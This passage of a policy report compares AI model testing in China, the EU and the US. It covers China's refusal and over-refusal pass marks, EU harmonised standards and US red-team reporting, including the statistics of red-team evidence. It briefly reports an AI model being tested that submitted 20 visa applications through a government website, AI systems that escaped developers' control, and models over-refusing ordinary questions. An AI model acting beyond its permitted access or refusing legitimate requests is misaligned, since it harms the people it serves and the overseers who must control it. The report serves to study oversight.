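| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by software | the same bank | 1,000 | at least 90% |
| Refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

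The last check prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse anything remotely political. The questions the model should answer must therefore cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

A 90% pass rate allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but users of the finished service should see fewer, because the standard applies the rate to the model's output before any filter removes or rewrites it. The national standard has the 90% rule in its main text and the two refusal rates only in an appendix "for reference", whereas TC260-003 had all three in its main text.

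### How a model passes or fails

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with question banks of the minimum size. Human reviewers find a risk in 70 of 1,000 answers, and the software flags 85 in its own sample of 1,000. The model scores 93% and 91.5%, and passes both checks. It also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 97%. But it refuses 27 of the 300 ordinary questions too, including one about the dates of a dynasty. That is 9%, and the limit is 5%. The national standard requires a model to pass every check, so this one fails because it is too cautious.

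The company retrains the model to be more forthcoming. It now refuses only 9 ordinary questions (3%), but it fails again because it refuses only 279 of the questions it should refuse (93%), when it needs to refuse 285. After a third round of training, it refuses 287 of the questions it should refuse (95.7%) and 13 ordinary ones (4.3%), so it passes as long as its other scores are still high enough. TC260-003 let a company that failed a check report that it "partially" met the requirements and explain how it would fix the problem. Officials then had to decide whether that was enough.

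The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together, with no minimum for each. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that gets all 25 wrong and everything else right still passes, with 97.5%. A model can also pass by luck. One that would refuse 470 of the 500 questions in the refusal bank is at 94%, below the required 95%, but it has about a one in six chance of reaching 95% on a random sample of 300. If the first sample goes badly, the company can test again with a new one.

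### More filings and new rules in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, 302 generative services had completed the national filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Cyberspace Administration registration of generative AI services*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 services at the end of 2025, along with 435 apps that had registered locally because they used a filed model. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest official figures, 1,245 services and 955 apps as of 31 October 2026. The number of apps is now growing faster than the number of services, as one would expect if more companies build on existing models instead of training their own.

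The most prominent legal change affected the testing and filing procedure the least. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective January 2026, to add provisions on AI safety and development, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025), a law firm's monthly digest. The newsletter AI Safety in China says the new clause shows political attention but creates no new legal requirements.

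Narrower rules have had more practical effect. A mandatory national standard for labelling AI-generated content has applied since 1 September 2025, according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued rules for services that imitate a human companion. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reported that they set safety requirements from launch to shutdown and forbid providers from passing users' conversations to third parties. The rules came into force in July, and one companion service was among the 133 services that completed a filing in September and October. The CAC also records filings for models that run on phones. The national standard requires these models to check their output against a keyword list and keep safety logs, because the company can't monitor each conversation on its servers.

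Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) also covers a campaign against misuse of AI in which the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules. Three months later, the two lists together had only about 2,200 entries, so most of those products were probably on neither. Some may not have needed a filing, but many AI products still seem to reach the Chinese public without a government test.

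### What the tests achieve

Chinese regulators can try a public-facing model before its release and block it from the market. In the United States, testing before release is voluntary. China's standard is also far more concrete than the EU's duty to reduce "systemic risk". A Chinese developer knows that its model must refuse at least 285 of 300 test prompts.

Chinese officials present the regime as a balance between development and security, and the Measures put "equal emphasis" on the two. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing of large models and reduce its cost to companies. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who is listed among the drafters of both test standards, argued in the state-run China Daily that "small, fast and targeted" rules can keep pace with the technology, while a single comprehensive framework may not. The additions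 of 2025 and 2026 fit that description fairly well. For example, rules for companion chatbots took effect while work on a general AI law was still under way.

Outside critics object mostly to what the tests measure. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accepts that some of the 31 risks match international practice but argues that the standard puts the regime's political security first. The standard's requirements partly support this. Each risk in the first group needs 200 blocked keywords and 50 test questions, while a risk such as invasion of privacy needs 20 questions and no keywords. The bank of questions to refuse has to cover only the first two groups, so it need not include any questions about self-harm. But the first group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which companies elsewhere filter too, so it would be wrong to count all of it as censorship.

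The requirements clearly affect political answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI* put the same sensitive questions in Chinese to three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, from accounts set to New York. All three kept strictly to the official line. The over-refusal check doesn't detect this because it counts refusals, not answers that recite the official account of an event.

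Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rules offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly help the industry, by showing companies what the state wants and coordinating their efforts. If Zhang is right, the filing is partly a service to developers, as the one-on-one guidance in Beijing certainly seems to be.

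Outsiders can't easily settle this because the CAC publishes so little. Its notices list the services that completed a filing, but not the test scores, the officials' own questions or the models that needed several attempts. So nobody outside the process can recheck a Chinese filing the way researchers rechecked New York's audits.

A fixed question bank is also a limited test, even with monthly updates. The company writes the questions, and the standard suggests training the model on such questions and then retesting it, without requiring new ones for the final test. A model can learn to handle 2,000 known questions and still give a harmful answer to a new phrasing, which is what a red team would look for. The officials' unpublished questions partly address this. But specialised agencies now coach companies for the official test, much as tutors prepare students for an exam, according to a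 Wall Street Journal report summarised in TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. Coaching raises scores but doesn't necessarily make the model safer.

The largest gap concerns severe risks. None of the 31 categories names biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test for these risks, and the requirements of the national standard that followed omit the clause. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 published in 2025, explores how to grade risks by severity, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework is a technical document, so no filing depends on it.

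Professor Zhang Linghan said in an interview, reported in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, that China doesn't require regular red teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. China Daily reports that seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments, which may fill part of the gap. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, found that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter, not a research priority. Such labs are unlikely to test much for dangers that the pre-release filing doesn't cover.

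## Technical standards as a route to legal compliance in the EU

Unlike China's test standard, the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets no exact pass marks for developers. For example, it requires a "high-risk" AI system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but leaves the details of how a company can show this to technical standards, which private organisations write. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but those that do gain a legal advantage.

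The act classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose, not their training compute. Annex III lists some high-risk uses, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. Systems that a company builds for its own use count too. The high-risk rules therefore apply to a developer that ranks its job applicants with an in-house model, but not normally to one whose in-house model only writes code. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, for which a Code of Practice serves some of the same purposes as standards do for high-risk systems.

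Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for a high-risk system: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the company itself to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI.

### How a standard gains legal force

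The European Commission starts the process with a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies from 34 European countries, including some outside the EU. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. The national bodies then collect comments and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry, and a second, formal vote normally follows.

After publication, the standard gains legal effect only once the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it does this only if it has reviewed the text and found that it accurately reflects the act. The standard then becomes a "harmonised standard" that confers a "presumption of conformity". As the Commission explained in its request to the two associations, a high-risk system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements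 the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the system, but it has to show what is wrong with it.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October draft of the standard for quality management systems, lists other options for a company that doesn't want to follow a harmonised standard or can't because none exists. One is to follow "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. The act allows the Commission to adopt them if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a text that falls short, for example on fundamental rights. Following common specifications brings the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard.

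The company can also use another standard or its own method, but it must then document how it meets each legal requirement and justify its choice with objective evidence. Harmonised standards are therefore legally voluntary but still attractive, especially to a small firm that lacks the resources to dispute the meaning of "appropriate" with a regulator.

### When a company may check itself

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a "conformity assessment" to check that it meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring software, the company can do this itself. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. New York City requires an independent auditor for hiring tools, but that auditor has to check much less.

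Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the only systems in Annex III that may need outside assessment. Their makers may check compliance themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a "notified body", an outside certification organisation that a national authority has approved. A finished standard can therefore reduce outside scrutiny, because a company that fully applies it can use its own staff instead of an independent assessor.

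AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure, which often already involves a notified body. According to BSI (2026), the British standards organisation, which also sells certification, the assessor examines and monitors the quality management system, reviews the technical documentation, and verifies the models and datasets, which is the only step that involves examining the AI directly.

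### One duty, from the law to the evidence

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the software to be appropriately accurate, and Article 17 requires the company to have written procedures for testing it before, during and after development. Neither article specifies what to test or what result is good enough.

Under clause 8.3 of the October 2025 draft, the company must define the software's intended purpose and translate the law into requirements that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable. "The ranking should be accurate" would be too vague, so the company might instead require the software to agree with a panel of experienced recruiters on at least 90% of 1,000 past applications.

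Clause 8.4 then requires a test plan with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The tests must be reproducible and cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Suppose the software agrees with the recruiters on 91.8% of the 1,000 applications and passes. The company also foresees that some employers will use it to choose managers, where agreement drops to 70%. The company must record that result and its response, such as blocking that use.

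An assessor would ask for the test plan, the reasons for the 90% limit, the test data, the results and the record of what the company did about the failure. The draft also requires the company to link these documents to the exact version on sale. An assessor could then discover that the company had tested an older model, had never considered misuse or had chosen the limit after it saw the score. The law firm CMS says the draft translates Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit, which seems fair.

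But the company chose the 90% limit itself. Clause 8.4 requires a limit without specifying one, so a competitor could choose 75% and satisfy the same clause. An assessor can ask a company to explain its choice but has no official figure to compare it with.

The presumption of conformity also covers only the part of the act that each clause supports, as listed in an annex to the draft. Clause 8.4 supports the duty in Article 17 to have test procedures, not the duty in Article 15 to be accurate. For accuracy, the company needs another standard, prEN 18229-2, or its own justification. The draft supports the requirement to include risk management in the quality system only if the company's risk management also complies with Article 9.

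Standards also make the authorities' other powers more useful, because an official who demands a test plan is more likely to get one if the company has already had to write it. Under the draft, a company must be able to answer an authority's reasoned request with the documents that show compliance, including logs under its control. It must also have procedures to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if the incident involves critical infrastructure.

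### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The quality management standard was the first to make it through the whole process. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that it "changes everything", which is a lot to claim for a standard that mainly covers one article. The standards for the requirements on the AI systems themselves are further behind:

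| Subject | Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; German public comment period ended 11 November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft; publication planned for May 2027 |

The letters "pr" mark a draft. The date for risk management comes from *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry by DIN, the German standards body. The dates for the last two come from iTeh Standards' catalogue pages *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. According to a Luxembourg government fact sheet from Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 under development. The work is less advanced than the figure of 18 suggests, because it includes technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

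The catalogue pages also show that the logging draft went to enquiry in May 2026, 15 months after its due date of February 2025, and that the cybersecurity draft was more than eight months late. The order of events probably explains part of the delay. The Commission made its original request in 2023, a year before the act was final, so the committee began work on the standards while the law's text could still change. The Commission later decided to revise its request.

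In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the formal vote on a standard if its enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. The two associations called this an "exceptional and temporary measure". As a result, a flaw found during the enquiry may remain in the harmonised standard.

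Even this wasn't enough to meet the original schedule. Most duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its preamble attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

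*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products begin in August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as planned.

The new dates leave little room for delay. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard appears in May 2027 and follows the same timeline, it will take effect around the end of August, three months before companies have to comply. They can use the draft to prepare, but another delay like the last one would push the standard past the new deadline.

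*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mostly give the EU more time. Raposo thinks the act requires too much of high-risk systems, and a delay doesn't change those requirements. This is a little too harsh on the Omnibus, which also narrows the definition of a "safety component". AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, so fewer products should need a high-risk assessment. People who worry that the act protects too little object to the delay itself, because an applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool in 2027 will lack most of the protection that the act promised for 2026.

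### What a management certificate covers

Companies can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A certification body checks whether the company has policies on AI, has made people responsible for them, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects its mistakes. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, is by contrast voluntary advice. It is organised around four activities: "govern" (assign responsibility and set policy), "map" (work out where a system will be used and whom it could harm), "measure" (test and track the risks) and "manage" (decide what to do about them). NIST doesn't certify anyone against the framework, and a company that claims to follow it may have adopted all of it or only parts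 of it.

Neither document brings a presumption of conformity in the EU. To provide one, JTC 21 wrote a quality management standard that Smith calls "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The European draft borrows passages from the international standard but changes their purpose. It defines "quality" as compliance with the act. The draft on risk management covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and states that it is not meant for risks to the organisation itself.

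Certification to a management standard, including EN 18286, doesn't show how well a product performs. The company in the earlier example might also sell a tool for hiring nurses, require it to be at least 70% accurate, and record a score of 71%. Both tools would have gone through the same procedure, with a test plan, a limit and a recorded pass, so one certificate could cover both. The October 2025 draft specifies that the documents describing the quality system should be common to all of a company's AI systems. A hospital that saw the certificate would learn that the company tests its products. To learn that the nursing tool is wrong 29% of the time, it would need the tool's technical documentation, which the draft intends for auditors and authorities.

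Management standards have an advantage over tests of a particular model because they still apply after the model changes. In Kwon and Casper's example, a developer retrains its system daily, so a single test in January wouldn't cover later versions. The draft requires a company to review every change, planned or not, for new risks. The company may also describe expected changes in advance, with the tests and limits that each new version has to pass, so that routine retraining doesn't require a new conformity assessment. This is sensible for a model that learns continuously, but it also gives companies a reason to describe the expected changes as broadly as an assessor will accept.

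### Who should write the standards

The main argument for leaving standards to technical committees is expertise. Legislators can't know which accuracy tests are reproducible or what a useful log contains, and the people who do know tend to work for companies that build AI. Experts can also revise a standard without reopening the law, which in principle makes standards faster than legislation. In this case, however, the committee was so late that the legislature had to change the law to give it more time.

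Critics reply that companies have too much influence over the standards they must comply with. JTC 21's work is also hard for outsiders to follow. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft on risk management, which is an obstacle for a volunteer group that wants to comment on several drafts, though not for a software company.

One critic took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In a document on the case, the Ombudsman records questions about which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how diverse the experts in JTC 21 are. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission can act on this because it writes the requests and decides which standards gain legal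 effect.

At least one civil society group, the consumer organisation ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But taking part doesn't guarantee that a group gets what it wants, as the wording of the October 2025 draft shows. In a standard, "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. Under the draft, a company "shall" have a test plan, but it "should consider" consulting the people whose rights its system may affect. An example in the draft calls it "essential" to consult workers about recruitment software, but examples aren't binding, so a company could skip the consultation and still conform.

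The objection about value judgements is the most serious, because better representation would only partly answer it. Article 9 requires companies to reduce risks as far as technically feasible and to judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". An engineer can estimate how many qualified applicants a hiring tool will wrongly reject, but deciding how many make the risk to their rights unacceptable is a political and moral choice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) raised this problem when the act was still a proposal that required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". They considered that test unworkable if read narrowly, and preferred a version from the European Parliament that added reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits, which at least made the value judgements more explicit.

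CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of the standard now in preparation, also "does not specify acceptable risk levels", but it requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. It has annexes on fundamental rights and on the evidence behind a company's criteria, which should make a careless choice easier to spot. The legislature left the committee to decide how much risk Europeans must accept, but under the draft the company that wants to sell the product would decide. This partly answers the fear that a private committee will make that decision.

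There are good reasons not to set one numerical limit for everything from exam software to border control. A legislature or the Commission could still set limits for particular uses, as China does for chatbots, and would then have to defend them in public. Common specifications would be one way to set them.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed creating a standards body for the AI industry, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

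Such a body could draw on knowledge of the most capable models that few people in JTC 21 are likely to have, and three companies can agree faster than 34 national standards bodies. It would also worsen the conflict of interest, because the developers would write the criteria for their own models and would not have to hold an enquiry open to outsiders. Its standards would not by themselves create a presumption of conformity in the EU. The October 2025 draft lets the maker of a high-risk system use a method that an industry body recommends, but the maker must then prove that the method satisfies the law.

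## US federal policy from compulsory red-team reports to voluntary testing

An American president can act on AI much faster than the EU can finish a standard, but the next president can reverse that action just as quickly. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and their red-team results to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. Since then federal officials have tested models only with the developers' consent, although by late 2026 the White House was describing some cooperation as compulsory.

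### The 2023 reporting order

Executive Order 14110 mostly assigned tasks to government departments, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classes it as applying mainly to the government. But one section told the Department of Commerce to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Developers had to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected them, as well as who held the models' weights and how the weights were secured. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done about any problems the tests found.

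Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Companies also had to report the location and total power of any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in under two weeks:

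10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

Real training runs take longer because chips never reach their theoretical maximum speed. But officials would at least have known about the machine before anyone used it to train a model. That partly solves the problem that a regulator can't ask about a model it has never heard of.

The order required developers to report red-team results but did not itself require them to run any tests. NIST, the federal standards institute, was to write guidance on how to test. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to include any results on certain dangers, such as biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and models that copy themselves.

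The order drew its legal force from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to demand information from companies, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A large developer could easily have afforded the fine, but the prison term might have worried its executives.

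In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made these demands routine. Every quarter, a company would have had to state whether it had trained a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. If so, it would have had 30 days to answer a list of questions from Commerce. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

Critics argued that Congress had passed the act to keep the military supplied, not to let a president supervise commercial software. The government's best reply was that Commerce had used section 705 for years to survey industries that matter to defence. That is a reasonable precedent for a single survey, but a permanent quarterly duty is harder to defend because it looks like ordinary regulation, which normally requires a law written for the purpose. No court had ruled on the question when Trump revoked the order, and the quarterly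 rule never took effect. The law firm Ropes & Gray dates the revocation to January 2025 in its review of later policy.

### How a red-team exercise produces evidence

The reports Commerce wanted could only be as good as the tests behind them. The organisers of a red-team exercise first choose a specific harm to test for. A grader can judge whether "the model gives a novice a plan that an expert considers workable", but "the model is dangerous" is too vague to test. The organisers then recruit people who know the subject well enough to tell a workable plan from one that only sounds plausible.

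Next they decide what access the testers get and how much effort they may spend. The report has to state both, because results from ten hours with the public product can't be compared with results from ten weeks with a version that has no filters. The testers record every attempt, including the failures, because three successes in 10 attempts mean something different from three in 10,000.

Red-team tests need a baseline that shows what people could do without the model. RAND, an American research institute, included one in a 2024 red-team study. Small teams planned a fictional biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Without the internet-only teams, RAND might have blamed the model for information that anyone could find with a search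 engine. The finding applies only to the models of 2023, which are far weaker than today's.

A single success proves that a weakness exists. It is much harder to interpret a clean result, in which every attempt fails. Suppose the testers make *n* independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

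(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the "rule of three". After 300 failed attempts to break the safeguard, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/300, or about 1%. The test can't distinguish a perfect safeguard from one that fails about once in every hundred attempts.

With a limit of one per cent, a safeguard in a popular product could still fail 100 times a day if users make 10,000 such attempts daily. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 attempts without a success. At 20 minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one expert. Automated testing is cheaper, but someone has to check that the software tries what a skilled person would try.

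The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If the 300 attempts are 30 small variations on each of ten ideas, and variations of the same idea tend to fail together, the testers have learnt little more than they would from ten attempts. The limit then rises from 1% to about 26%.

Real attackers break the assumption more dangerously because they adapt. They study each refusal and change their approach, so their hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than their first. Once one of them finds a method that works, it may work almost every time, and others can copy it. The 1% limit applies only to attempts like those the testers made. Even an attacker who didn't adapt and had a 1% chance on each try would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. A report that a red team "found no failures" is therefore nearly useless unless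 it also gives the number and variety of attempts and the testers' skill.

### The order of June 2026

After the revocation, the government could still test models through the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) attributes the change to the administration's shift from safety to growth. Testing continued under the new name, and according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, CAISI has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

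The White House then did more in response to models that could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

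A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks, before attackers have the same tool.

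The 30 days therefore run up to the model's release to the developer's partners, not to the public. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could get access from 2 August. But if the developer releases the model to everyone at once, the order sets no period for the government's access.

The order also states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence, permit or clearance for new models. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that less than two weeks earlier Trump had declined to sign a nearly identical text because it might stifle innovation. The only substantive difference was that the earlier text gave the government 90 days.

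The order improves on its predecessor by basing its threshold on what a model can do instead of on its training compute. But because the threshold is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. Ropes & Gray adds that the criteria will not go through the public comment that is usual for federal standards. There is a good argument for some secrecy, because publishing a cyber benchmark would encourage the kind of coaching that Chinese companies get for their government's test.

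The threshold is also based only on cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet it, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to test that model.

### How voluntary the testing remained

Both law firms doubted that the scheme would stay entirely voluntary. Ropes & Gray expected companies that stayed out to face informal pressure, and Davis Wright Tremaine wondered whether officials might use the review to win concessions from developers. Outsiders could not easily check these concerns because the government did not publish the framework. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House to ask for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The government could keep the test questions secret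 and still tell the public which companies have joined and what happens when a test finds something serious.

Later that month, after reports of AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration's tone changed in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, responded that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional" (quoted in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

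The statement covered incidents, not testing before release, and named no penalty or means of enforcement. A company that ignores it risks angering the administration, which can hurt a firm that wants federal contracts, but the statement creates no legal duty. The 2023 order, by contrast, relied on a statute, although that legal basis was disputed.

### The testing centre and the White House

CAISI had meanwhile become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited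 both men to help manage the centre.

In an Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said anonymously that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

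Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true. But if the centre publishes no findings, no one outside government can tell whether officials have softened them, so publishing results matters more for trust than being independent of the White House.

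The centre is also short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 and which also tests models by agreement. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. They have since diverged, but neither has the legal power to compel developers to provide models for testing.

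The British institute still publishes, even when the subject is embarrassing. In October 2026 it released an investigation of one of its own tests, which had affected a real outside software project in July. Its record is good evidence that voluntary testing can be serious work if a government pays for it, but it doesn't show what would happen if an important developer refused.

### The Schatz-Warner bill

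Some senators want to require developers to share new models with the federal government before releasing them to the public, instead of leaving that choice to the developers. Around the start of October 2026, three Democrats, Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim, tried to force a vote on a bill that would impose this requirement and create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). Schatz told Grube that AI agents were already causing real harm and that the companies should not regulate themselves.

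PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a bill sponsored by Warner that fits this description and may be the same one. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST. Developers would have to register their frontier models and give the NSA the weights and details of how the models run at least 21 days before putting them on the market. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available.

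The weights would give the NSA white-box access. But the minimum fine is only $3 million for 30 days, a small fraction of what a leading model costs to train. Unless the authorities set the fine well above the minimum, a developer in a close race might decide to pay it.

Three weeks is also a short time for a red team. Ten experts working eight hours a day for 15 working days have 1,200 hours in total, enough for 3,600 attempts of 20 minutes each. If they spent all their time on a single harm and never succeeded, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the success rate per attempt at about one in 1,200, provided the attempts were independent. With six harms to test, the limit for each would be about one in 200. The NSA could do better with automated tests and direct access to the weights, but finding no problems in 21 days would still be weak evidence of safety.

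The Future of AI Innovation Act, which a bipartisan group of senators revived in February 2026, would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with the industry. It would give the centre's work a basis in statute but would not oblige developers to take part. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make testing at the Department of Energy compulsory. Richard Blumenthal, one of its sponsors, argues in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that companies have rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing.

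### Voluntary or compulsory testing

One argument for voluntary testing is speed. The administration needed only an order to set up the 2026 framework, and it can change the tests whenever models improve. Engineers may also be franker with testers who cannot punish their employer. A company that knows a bad result could block its product has a reason to have lawyers vet its documents and to show the testers as little as it can. Ropes & Gray also warns that handing over a model before release puts intellectual property at risk even under the voluntary scheme, and a compulsory one would extend that risk to every developer it covered.

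These are real advantages, but they all depend on the developer's willingness to take part. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, made this point in a September letter to Senate leaders, signed by Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations. The letter welcomed the companies' recent promises but argued that the companies themselves decide how far those promises extend. It called for compulsory, independent audits and for examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Neither the June order nor the Schatz-Warner bill, as Grube describes it, clearly covers a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

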